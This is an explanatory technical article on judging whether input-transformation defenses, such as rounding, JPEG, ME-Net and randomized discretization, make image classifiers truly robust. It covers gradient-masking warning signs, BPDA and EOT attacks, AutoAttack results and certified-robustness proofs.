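| Feature-squeezing detector, CIFAR-10 | Knew the network, not the detector | Caught about 85% of successful adversarial examples | Misclassified example found for every image, with lower average detection scores than unaltered images |
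| Total variation minimization | Had the retrained network, not the transformation; dissimilarity 0.06 | 31% to 48% accuracy | 0% accuracy |
| Image quilting | Had the retrained network, not the transformation; dissimilarity 0.06 | 31% to 40% accuracy | 0% accuracy; untested when the patch database is secret |

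## How can an evaluator tell that robustness comes from a broken gradient?

The most common sign of a broken gradient is a strong attack that does worse than a weak one. An attacker with more information, more steps or a larger perturbation budget can copy anything a more restricted attacker does, so a worse result means something is wrong with the attack. An evaluator can also inspect the gradient and run attacks that don't need it.

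### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a masked gradient:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation succeed less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

PGD takes many steps, so it should fool the model more often than the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one. If it fools the model less often, the gradient may be wrong or may change direction over short distances. PGD then gets stuck at a small local maximum of the loss, while a single step of 8 gray levels jumps past it. Plain rounding does not produce this sign because its gradient is exactly zero, so neither attack moves the image and both have the same success rate.

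An attack that receives a zero gradient also passes a common test of whether it has run long enough. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same, which it does if the attack never moves the image. They also suggest plotting the loss at each step. This is more useful here because the loss should mostly rise, and a zero gradient gives a flat line.

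White-box attackers can always run a black-box attack, so they should never do worse than black-box attackers. If they do, the gradient is probably broken. A shattered gradient gives PGD no useful direction to follow, while a black-box attack still works because it uses the classifier's outputs or the gradient of another network. In the original tests of thermometer encoding, transferred examples did more damage than the white-box attack.

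A larger budget can only help the attacker, because every perturbation of at most 4 gray levels is also allowed at a budget of 8. With no limit, success should reach 100%, because the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. But PGD with a zero gradient stays where it started, so its success neither rises with the budget nor reaches 100%. A random starting point can hide this, because at a very large budget the starting point is itself heavy noise and fools most classifiers. The evaluator should therefore also run this test from the original image.

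Random sampling is a very weak attack, so it should not succeed where PGD fails. Suppose a linear score has 3,072 weights of equal size. Raising or lowering each input value at random typically changes the score by √3072, or about 55, times the effect of one value, because most of the effects cancel. Choosing every direction correctly, as a sound gradient allows, changes it by 3,072 times the effect of one value. The best of 100,000 random attempts would typically achieve only about 8% of that change. Real networks are not linear, but a gradient attack that does worse than random sampling is probably hardly working.

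### Checking the gradient directly

The quickest check is to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image x and count its nonzero entries. The evaluator should also compute the gradient with respect to the transformed image g(x). If the gradient is nonzero at g(x) but zero at x, the transformation is blocking it.

If both gradients are zero, the loss may be the problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Its scores were so large that limited numerical precision made almost every entry of the gradient zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. An improved PGD reduced accuracy to 79.7% with the cross-entropy loss and to 41.2% with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

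Counting a gradient's nonzero entries doesn't show whether it points in a useful direction. To test that, the evaluator can compare the gradient with a finite difference, which estimates the slope from the loss at two points. The points must be far enough apart to cross a rounding threshold. Programmers often check derivative code with tiny steps, but rounding passes that check because the computed derivative and the estimate are both zero.

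With 3-bit rounding, measuring the slope over 2 gray levels usually gives 0, while measuring it over a full rounding step of 36.4 levels gives the average slope of 1. JPEG rounds each coefficient in steps set by its divisor. Brightening a whole block by 2 gray levels raises its first coefficient by 16, which is one full step at quality 50.

Testing 3,072 values one at a time is slow, so many attacks move them all at once in random directions. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual formula, which averages

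[(L(x + μu) − L(x)) / μ] · u

over many random directions u, drawn from a normal distribution. The average approaches the gradient of a smoothed loss, meaning the mean loss over a cloud of points of width μ around the image. The smoothed loss has a slope even where the real loss is flat. For a pixel at gray level 90, the smoothed 3-bit rounding function has a slope of 0 at μ = 0.1 gray levels, 1.8 at μ = 8 and 1.0 at μ = 18.

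The evaluator can also plot the loss along a straight line through the image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) does this in a random direction and an adversarial one, and treats sudden jumps in the loss as a sign of obfuscated gradients. If the gradient is zero, the evaluator needs another way to find the adversarial direction, such as a transferred example or BPDA.

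Rounding makes the loss change in jumps, which a plot can miss if its points are too far apart. If the evaluator moves every pixel of a stored 8-bit image up or down at the same speed, with 3-bit rounding in place, pixels can cross a threshold at only seven points within each gray level of movement, 1/7 of a level apart. A plot of the loss with a point every 0.01 levels shows a staircase, but a plot with one point per level can look smooth. A safer test is to compare the overall rise of the curve with the slope that the software reports at its start. If the loss climbs steadily but the reported slope is zero, the gradient is broken.

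### Attacks that do not need the classifier's gradient

Rounding does not interfere with the search in a transfer attack, because the search uses a substitute network with a usable gradient. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a substitute as similar as possible to the target. For a defense with an input transformation, the obvious choice is the network f without the transformation. They also suggest using adversarially trained networks and attacking several substitutes at once. The adversarial examples should fool the substitute with high confidence, because a transformation easily undoes a perturbation that barely works.

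A score-based attack submits images to the defended system and uses the probabilities or scores it returns. Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which adds a random pattern of equal-sized increases and decreases to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original, and compares the two losses. Averaging over many patterns gives a direction in which to change the image. With 3-bit rounding and changes of one gray level, about 170 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values differ between the two versions after rounding, so the losses usually differ too.

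Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It picks a random square in the image, changes the perturbation there, and keeps the change only if it brings the classifier closer to an error. In the ℓ∞ version, the perturbation takes its largest allowed values, so with a budget of 8 a pixel can move by 16 gray levels. A move that large crosses a 3-bit quantization threshold 44% of the time. Large squares also change the average brightness of whole JPEG blocks, and compression largely preserves that average.

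Croce and Hein included Square Attack in AutoAttack, their standard set of four attacks, because it works differently from the others. The other three are two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, and FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks fail badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always works well. The table gives the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks under perturbations of up to about 8 gray levels. One is the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The other, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, which makes its output jump as the input changes.

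| Attack | Mądry and colleagues' network | Xiao and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 79.3% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| PGD, scale-free loss | 44.3% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 53.1% | 20.4% |
| Best attack on each image | 44.0% | 18.5% |

On the adversarially trained network, the accuracies under the three gradient attacks are within half a percentage point of one another, and all three attacks lower accuracy more than Square Attack does. On the other network, accuracy under the gradient attacks ranges from 32% to 79%, FAB doesn't fool the classifier on any image, and Square Attack lowers accuracy more than all three. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues treated this as a warning in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, and reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, which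 reduced accuracy to 7.4%.

A black-box attack that beats gradient attacks by only a small margin is weaker evidence of a broken gradient. One of the handwritten-digit networks that Croce and Hein tested has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.3%. Square Attack, which is black-box, reduced its accuracy to 94.0%, while the best gradient attack reduced it to 94.9%. The gradient attacks had missed some adversarial examples, but the proof shows that nearly all of the measured robustness was real.

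Label-only attacks use only the classifier's predicted label. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image, usually far from the original, and takes random steps toward the original, rejecting any step that makes the classifier right again. HopSkipJump also works along the boundary between right and wrong labels, but it uses the labels of many slightly altered images to estimate which way the boundary faces. Rounding doesn't stop these attacks, because the label must still change somewhere between a correctly classified image and a misclassified one, and binary search finds such a point without a gradient.

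### Why a failed attack settles little

Gradient-free attacks may fail because they run out of queries. Carlini and colleagues note that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. A query limit makes sense for an attacker who uses a paid online service, but an evaluator who has the model on their own computer can run more queries.

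Randomness also weakens these attacks, which matters for total variation minimization and image quilting. Croce and Hein tested one randomized network that had 82.4% accuracy without an attack. Square Attack reduced its accuracy only to 78.6%, even though it averaged over 20 runs before accepting each change. PGD with averaged gradients reduced it to 48.8%.

Some recent defenses deliberately distort the scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) leaves the predicted label unchanged but alters the margin, the gap between the two highest scores. With the paper's settings, a true margin of 3.1 appears as 0.9 and a true margin of 2.0 appears as 3.2. An attacker who reduces the true margin from 3.1 to 2.0 therefore sees it grow and rejects the improvement. On one ImageNet network, accuracy under Square Attack with 2,500 queries was 1.6% without the defense and 72.3% with it.

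Fu and colleagues also tried modified attacks. The most successful one against this network, which sometimes accepts apparently worse images to escape such traps, left 60.9% accuracy. But the same attack left 58.1% on the undefended network, so much of the 60.9% probably reflects a weak attack rather than a strong defense. The defense never changes a label, so every adversarial example for the original network still works. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the defense makes no difference to label-only attacks.

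Javeri and colleagues also keep the top label, but choose the returned probabilities so that the direction an attacker infers from them differs as much as possible from the true one. On an ImageNet network, this defense cut Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 97.9% to 33.8%. Their two adaptive versions of the attack succeeded less often than the unmodified one, on 24.0% and 30.1% of images. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues treat such a result as a sign of a problem with the evaluation.

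Both defenses aim to make attacks through an online service harder, and they may succeed. They also show how an evaluator using AutoAttack could overestimate robustness. Rounding at the input would disable AutoAttack's three gradient attacks, and distorted scores at the output would weaken Square Attack. A classifier with both could score well on AutoAttack even if all its adversarial examples remained.

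The undated paper *Less is more* describes AutoAttack as the most used evaluation framework, but AutoAttack is not designed for classifiers with shattered gradients. AutoAttack added automatic warnings about unsuitable models in September 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms' *auto-attack* page. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack, excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that quantize their input. Croce and colleagues explain that these classifiers need attacks built for the particular defense, such as BPDA, and that such attacks are hard to standardize. An evaluator therefore has to build an attack for the particular input transformation.

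Testing a defense with adaptive attacks may not be enough to establish its robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defenses whose designers had already tried to test them this way. Carlini and colleagues call their evaluation checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect that some completely ineffective defenses would pass it.

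### A procedure for testing a classifier with an input transformation

1. State the perturbation budget, measured on the original image, and assume that the attacker knows the transformation. Record accuracy on unaltered images and on images with random noise of the same size.
2. Attack the network without the transformation. If PGD fails here too, fix the attack code or the loss before going on.
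3. Compute the gradient at x and at g(x), and count the nonzero entries in each. Plot the loss along a line and compare its rise with the reported slope.
4. Replace any missing gradient using BPDA, trying more than one surrogate. If the transformation is random, first make the attack work with the random choices fixed, then average over fresh choices at every step.
5. Run this attack on the complete system with more steps and more restarts until accuracy stops falling. Repeat it at larger budgets, with and without a random start, and check that accuracy reaches zero.
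6. Run a transfer attack, a score-based attack and a label-only attack. If 100,000 queries per image are too many for the whole test set, use a few hundred images.
7. Count an image as correctly classified only if it survives every attack. If a gradient-free attack fools the classifier on images that the gradient attack missed, find out why, improve the gradient attack and return to step 4.
8. Report the result as an upper bound on robust accuracy, and publish the code and the trained network so that others can try to lower it.

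## Can an input transformation ever add real robustness?

An input transformation can add real robustness, but only in narrow circumstances. Rounding removes a perturbation completely when the attacker can't push any value across a threshold, a condition that images of handwritten digits nearly meet. Rounding at random thresholds can also be proven robust, though the proofs cover perturbations much smaller than the usual 8 gray levels per value. Making a transformation hard to approximate has worked less well, and much of the robustness that designers measured for such defenses probably came from testing with weak attacks.

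### Transformations designed to resist BPDA

BPDA attacks often use the identity as the surrogate, which makes most sense when g(x) is close to x. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, looked for transformations that break this assumption. They want g to have four properties:

- It leaves the network's predictions on ordinary images unchanged.
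- Its output is far from its input, so the identity is a poor surrogate.
- It is random, so an attacker can't find a better surrogate for a particular image.
- It is non-differentiable, which they expect to rule out EOT.

They got all four by chaining two operations, Feature Distillation and Random Distortion over Grids (RDG). Feature Distillation is the redesigned JPEG that kept more accuracy under BPDA than ordinary JPEG. RDG cuts the image into a grid and stretches or squeezes each cell by a random amount, which moves pixels and drops some of them. The combined output differs from the input by a root-mean-square distance of about 50 gray levels, compared with 18 for bit-depth reduction and 9 for total variation minimization.

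Qiu and colleagues tested the defense on 100 ImageNet images that the undefended network classified correctly. The attacker tried to make the network output a chosen wrong label and could change each image by a root-mean-square distance of up to 0.05, or 13 gray levels. They took this limit from Athalye and colleagues, whose 0.05 is almost certainly a typo for 0.005, which would mean the attacker was allowed about ten times the intended change.

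| Attack on Feature Distillation with RDG | Accuracy | Images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | not applicable |
| Fast gradient sign method, ignoring the defense, root-mean-square change 0.03 | 53% | 0% |
| BPDA with EOT, up to the 0.05 limit | 58% | 7% |
| EOT through RDG only, 50 rounds | 40% | 40% |
| EOT through RDG only, 10,000 rounds | 8% | 90% |

An attack that ignored Feature Distillation and optimized only through RDG worked far better than BPDA with EOT, which should be the strongest of these attacks because it takes the whole defense into account. A single-step attack computed on the undefended network, with a smaller perturbation, also left fewer images correctly classified than BPDA with EOT did. Both results are signs that the gradient used in BPDA with EOT was unreliable.

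BPDA probably failed because of its surrogate. Qiu and colleagues' explanation of the failure makes sense only if the identity replaced the whole pipeline, including the distortion, in the backward pass. If RDG moves part of the picture five pixels to the right, the identity assigns the gradient for that part to pixels five positions away from the ones the attacker needs to change. Averaging over many random distortions doesn't correct this, because no term in the average moves the gradient back.

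An attacker doesn't need the identity approximation for RDG, however. For a given random draw, each output pixel is a copy or a fixed mixture of input pixels, so the exact derivative is available. Qiu and colleagues found that EOT defeats RDG when RDG is used alone. They don't appear to have tried the natural attack on the combination, which runs both operations forward, differentiates RDG exactly and uses the identity approximation only for Feature Distillation. Sitawarin and colleagues later mixed exact and approximate gradients in this way against BaRT, and it was their strongest attack on the full defense.

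The distance between g(x) and x doesn't reliably indicate how hard g is to attack. The photographic negative, g(x) = 1 − x, is very far from x for most images, and replacing g with the identity on the backward pass gives exactly the wrong gradient direction. But the derivative of g is −1 everywhere, so the attacker only has to flip the gradient's sign.

According to the proposal's abstract, attack success stays below 7% even when the attacker spends dozens of GPU hours. Qiu and colleagues' own attack through RDG reached 90% in just under 20 hours, which they consider too much computing time to be practical. If that time covers all 100 images, it is about 12 minutes per image. They also slowed the attack by applying Feature Distillation repeatedly. Reaching 50% success took 59 rounds with one application, 538 with two and more than 10,000 with three. But this attack doesn't account for Feature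 Distillation, so it gets worse as that step removes more of the perturbation. *FenceBox* (2020), a platform for defenses of this kind, repeats the 40% figure and the argument about computing time. No one seems to have published an independent attack on this exact defense, so the best evidence against it still comes from its designers.

### ME-Net and two other transformations

Three of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in 2020 transform the input. ME-Net is the closest to Qiu and colleagues' idea. It drops a large random share of an image's pixels, reconstructs the image with a method that fills in missing matrix entries, and classifies the result with a network trained on such reconstructions. Mixup Inference blends the input with other, randomly chosen images and averages the network's scores. The third defense keeps only an image's largest wave-pattern coefficients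 and rebuilds the image from them.

ME-Net's original evaluation used BPDA with the identity as the surrogate and many random restarts, but each step used a gradient from a single random mask. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 40 masks per step. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Defense | Earlier adaptive attack | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues | Comparable network without the transformation |
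|---|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | see below |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

Adding ME-Net to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak, as it was with thermometer encoding.

They also found that ME-Net's output wasn't close to its input, although the identity surrogate assumes it is. With the reconstruction method they studied most, the output was roughly the masked image with its holes still in it. The identity still worked, slightly better than differentiating through the mask. This makes sense because raising a surviving pixel in the input still raises it in the output, even though the two images look very different.

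ME-Net added a little real robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked its network without the transformation, they had accurate gradients but still couldn't push accuracy below 10%, while an ordinary network usually falls to about 0%. ME-Net's network wasn't trained on adversarial examples, so the gain probably came from training on masked images.

The defense based on wave patterns targets attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. Its designers reported over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change 55 pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. All its steps were differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues implemented them in a framework that computes gradients, and a standard attack then fooled the network by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

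Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only on functions that are already nearly differentiable, so some transformations will resist it. But they also point out that someone can build a defense that stops any given attack without being robust. Resistance to BPDA is therefore weak evidence of robustness until other attacks fail too.

Sitawarin and colleagues made perhaps the most systematic search for a strong random transformation. They started from 33 types, made them all differentiable, and used an automated search to choose how often and how strongly to apply each. Their best CIFAR-10 defense correctly classified 81.1% of unaltered images and 29.9% under their attack at 8/255. The 29.9% is well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for adversarial training, and training the defense on adversarial examples still left it less robust.

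### Bit-depth reduction for malware detection

Some recent defenses still treat a non-differentiable step as protection. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) applies rounding to malware detection. Its detector reads 2,381 numerical features of a Windows program. It runs the network ten times with some units randomly switched off and measures uncertainty by the spread of the outputs. It keeps 8 bits per feature when uncertainty is low, 6 when moderate and 4 when high. When uncertain, it also gives more weight to a separate classifier that uses features the attacker should find harder to manipulate.

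In Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's main comparison, attacks succeeded 72.3% of the time on average without the defense and 34.4% with it. They also ran three attacks to rule out gradient masking.

| Attack on the defended detector | Success rate | Query limit |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 37.2% | not given |
| 20-step PGD | 35.2% | not given |
| BPDA with EOT | 31.5% | 50 |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 5,000 |
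| HopSkipJump | 18.7% | 3,000 |

The paper interprets the similar success rates as a sign of genuine robustness. But BPDA with EOT, the attack built for this defense, did worse than two standard attacks, which suggests that it stopped too early. If each of its ten random draws per step counted as a query, the limit of 50 queries allowed only five steps. The paper doesn't report results for more steps or an unlimited perturbation.

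They also don't report an attack on the uncertainty estimate, which controls the whole defense. Their Carlini-Wagner attack used a confidence setting of zero, so it stopped as soon as the label changed, where the detector's uncertainty is highest and the defense is most active. An attacker who continued until the detector gave a wrong label with high confidence might face 8-bit features and little influence from the backup classifier. Sharma and Chen got past feature squeezing by raising the same setting.

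The main argument for the defense is that it takes less computation than adversarial training. Adversarial training did better in the same comparison, with an average attack success rate of 28.6%, but Chaudhary and Doppalpudi report that it takes ten times the computation per sample, against 1.76 times for their method. This is odd because adversarial training changes only a network's parameters and normally adds no computation to a prediction. The tenfold figure seems to be the extra computation for training, which they put at 8 to 12 times.

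### Protecting a vision transformer's computing budget

*MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) defends a vision transformer's speed rather than its predicted label. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes each one as a token. To save computation, some versions drop the tokens that seem unimportant for a given image. An attacker can perturb the image so that the network keeps nearly all the tokens and runs more slowly.

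MOAT resizes the image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, applies a 3×3 median filter and compresses the result as a JPEG at quality 75. Goyal and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They measured attack success as the share of the computational savings that the attack eliminates.

| Network | Attack success without MOAT | Attack success with MOAT | Accuracy on unaltered images without MOAT | With MOAT |
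|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | 60.6% | 7.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 56.5% | 8.9% | 79.0% | 67.4% |

The defense takes almost no computation, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 7 to 12 points. Stronger settings cut the attack's success rate on DeiT-Small to 2.3% but also lower accuracy on unaltered images to 51.4%.

The attacker in these tests knew the network and how it drops tokens, but the attack did not model MOAT. Goyal and colleagues argue that random resizing would make an informed attack computationally demanding and that JPEG's rounding would make its gradients unreliable, but they report no such attack. An attacker can use known methods to handle each component, averaging gradients over random resizings, differentiating through the median filter, and treating JPEG as the identity when computing gradients. The scores that decide which tokens to keep depend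 smoothly on the transformed image, so the same methods should apply to them. The results show that MOAT disrupts perturbations made for the bare network, as JPEG had already done in 2016 for attacks on labels.

### Why handwritten digits are an exception

Rounding can remove a perturbation when the data are already close to the rounding levels. Most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or nearly white. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose the defender sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3. A black pixel can rise only to 0.3, which still rounds to 0, and a white pixel can fall only to 0.7, which still rounds to 1. The attacker can change the rounded value only of pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, which lie mostly along the edges of the strokes.

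A linear score illustrates how much rounding can help. Suppose 60 of the 784 pixels are gray, the rest are pure black or white, and every weight has size m. Without rounding, the attacker can shift the score by about 127m. Only half of the black and white pixels contribute to this shift, because a black pixel can't get darker and a white one can't get brighter. With rounding, about 30 of the gray pixels can cross the threshold in the useful direction, and each changes by a full unit, which shifts the score by 30m. Rounding therefore reduces the possible shift by about three quarters.

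Measurements on real digits also show a benefit. Xu and colleagues found that rounding pixels to black and white barely reduced accuracy. He and colleagues still fooled the network every time, but they needed perturbations 2.8 times as large as without rounding.

Rounding adds much less to a network that is already robust. Buckman and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST networks classified 94.23% of adversarial examples correctly with quantized inputs and 93.30% with plain ones. PGD can't run through rounding, so the two figures probably come from different attacks, and the true difference could be smaller or negative. Any gain should be small, because an ordinary network can learn to do the same job. A unit that computes max(0, x − 0.3) returns 0 for every black pixel the attacker has raised by up to 0.3. Unlike rounding, it has a usable gradient wherever it is active, so PGD can still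 test the network properly.

The protection also depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. An attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount can turn black pixels white, and rounding leaves those changes intact.

Photographs lack this structure because their pixel values spread across the whole range. Only about 6% of those values lie within 8 gray levels of the threshold for reduction to 1 bit, but an attacker can make each of them jump by 255 levels, so the average change the attacker can cause is no smaller than without the reduction.

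### Proofs for noise followed by rounding

Randomizing an image before reducing its bit depth makes it somewhat harder to attack. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) compared bit-depth reduction with and without this step, using BPDA and EOT on 100 ImageNet images. High-confidence adversarial examples needed a normalized ℓ2 distance below 0.02 without randomization, more than 0.025 with it, and more than 0.035 with twice as much randomness. The attack still succeeded, and a better one might exist.

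Some input transformations can be proved to add robustness. The defense in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, replaces each noisy pixel with the nearest of a few colors chosen for that image, and classifies the result. Because the noise is random, the original image x and an altered image x′ each produce a distribution of possible outputs. If the two distributions overlap enough, no classifier can treat them very differently.

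Zhang and Liang measure the difference between the two distributions by their KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The margin is the probability that the classifier gives the right label minus the probability of its most likely wrong label. They prove that

margin for x′ ≥ margin for x − √(2 · KL)

If the KL divergence is less than half the square of the original margin, the right label remains the most likely one, and a majority vote over enough random runs will return it. (The paper's formal statement reverses the inequality, but the text before it is correct.) The result holds for any classifier and any attack within the ℓ∞ budget, whether or not the attacker can compute a gradient.

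To see what the rounding contributes, suppose the levels are fixed at 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker's budget is 0.1. The noise is independent for each pixel, so the pixels' KL divergences add up. The margin can't exceed 1, so the total divergence must stay below 0.5.

| Change to the image | KL, noise alone | KL, noise and rounding |
|---|---|---|
| One black pixel, from 0 to 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.00003 |
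| 784 black pixels, from 0 to 0.1 | 392 | 0.02 |
| One gray pixel, from 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

Rounding turns a useless guarantee into a strong one for black pixels, because the noise almost never carries them past 0.5. It barely helps for a gray pixel near the threshold, and two of those are enough to break the proof. More noise doesn't solve the problem. At a standard deviation of 0.15, the gray pixel's contribution drops to 0.14, but black pixels begin to cross the threshold, and 784 of them contribute about 1.9. A smaller perturbation budget does help, since at 0.02 about 40 gray pixels near the threshold would fit within the limit.

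On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, Zhang and Liang's defense kept 94.4% accuracy under attack, while the same kind of network without the defense fell to 12.0%. They also report that the defense's provable accuracy is always higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack, but at this budget this guarantees only that it exceeds 12%. The 94.4% is an upper bound on the defense's robust accuracy, and possibly a loose one, because the attack ran on a smooth version of the defense that mixes the colors instead of choosing one. That approach had been much weaker than BPDA against thermometer encoding. Sitawarin and colleagues also suspect that the attack was too weak.

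Zhang and Liang found that pixels cluster around a few colors in ImageNet photographs as well as in MNIST. Chen and colleagues found no clear clusters in CIFAR-10, but the two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues pooled the colors of the whole dataset, while Zhang and Liang choose a separate palette for each image. A single photograph of a blue sky and a green field may well have two clusters. An attacker who changes the image can also shift a palette computed from it, so Zhang and Liang add noise when they choose the colors, and their bound includes a term for the information that still gets through the noise.

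### Random thresholds

The proof is simpler if the thresholds are random. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) draw a threshold s for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5. If s is less than 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 in two, and the pixel takes the midpoint of the part it falls in. If s is 1 or more, the pixel becomes 0.5, which erases its original value. The final classifier averages the network's scores over all draws of the thresholds.

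When an attacker changes pixel i by δᵢ, the rounded pixel changes only if its threshold lies between the old and new values, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/2λ. The probability that any rounded pixel changes is therefore at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ, where ‖δ‖₁ is the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. The network's scores lie between 0 and 1, so each average score can change by at most this amount. If the best label's average score exceeds the next highest by d, no perturbation with an ℓ1 distance below λd can change the predicted label.

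An attacker can exploit a fixed threshold by targeting pixels whose values are close to it. With random thresholds, each pixel is close to the threshold in only a small share of draws. Each draw still has a zero gradient almost everywhere, but the average output over thresholds drawn from a continuous distribution changes gradually with the image.

The proof doesn't require independent thresholds for different pixels, so all the pixels can share one. In an 8-bit image, only the thresholds between neighboring gray levels matter. With 2λ = 4 there are 1,020 of them, so the defender can run the network once for each and compute the average exactly. Levine and Feizi compare their method with an earlier one that used 100,000 random samples per image and still left a small chance that the guarantee was wrong. They report substantially larger guaranteed distances on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

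The method erases much of the image to obtain its guarantee. With 2λ = 4, each pixel value is erased in three quarters of the draws. If the best label leads by 0.8, the guarantee covers an ℓ1 distance of 1.6, or about 400 gray levels in total across the image. An attacker who changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 gray levels moves it an ℓ1 distance of 96, about 60 times what the guarantee covers. To cover that attack, λ would have to exceed 96 even with a perfect lead. Each value would then survive in only about 1 draw in 190. An average draw would keep 16 of the 3,072 values, too few for any classifier to recognize much. The method is useful against an attacker with a small total budget, but it can't prove robustness at the standard ℓ∞ budget.

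Fine rounding can also support a robustness proof by making the calculation manageable, although the robustness itself comes from averaging over noise. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) deals mainly with images whose values already lie on a grid. For other inputs, it suggests rounding to a fine grid before computing the guarantee. With 3,072 values and a spacing of 1/1000, rounding moves the input by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.028. (The paper gives 0.055, which is the result for a whole step instead of half a step.) The original and the altered input can each move this far, so rounding reduces the guaranteed distance by at most about 0.055.

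### Flat in small pieces, or constant over the whole region?

Whether a fixed transformation g protects a particular image x depends on which outputs g(x′) an attacker can reach within the perturbation budget. If every allowed x′ gives the same output, f(g(x′)) is also the same, and the transformation has removed the perturbation. If the outputs differ, a zero gradient shows only that g is flat in the immediate neighborhood of x.

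In their theoretical analysis, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi state that rounding to b bits removes any change smaller than 2⁷⁻ᵇ, which is 8 gray levels for 4 bits. This is true only for a value in the middle of a rounding interval. With their rounding formula, 16 stays at 16 after a change of up to 7 levels in either direction. But 23 also rounds to 16, and raising it by one level gives 32.

For rounding, an evaluator can check whether a threshold lies between x − ε and x + ε for each input value x. If none does for any value, the image is provably safe. If k values can each cross one threshold, the attacker can produce at most 2ᵏ different rounded images. With k = 10, the evaluator can run the network on all 1,024 and determine whether any attack succeeds without using a gradient. With 3-bit rounding and a budget of 8 gray levels, k is about 1,350 for a CIFAR-10 image, which leaves too many rounded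 images to test, so the evaluator has to search for adversarial examples instead.

JPEG at quality 50 also leaves the attacker many reachable outputs, because the average brightness of most blocks can still change.

For a random transformation, the evaluator has to compare the distributions of outputs for x and x′, as in the proofs for randomized rounding. Randomness alone does not make these distributions overlap. For example, if a defense shifts the whole picture by a random number of pixels, its output differs on every call, but each shifted image still contains nearly all of the perturbation.
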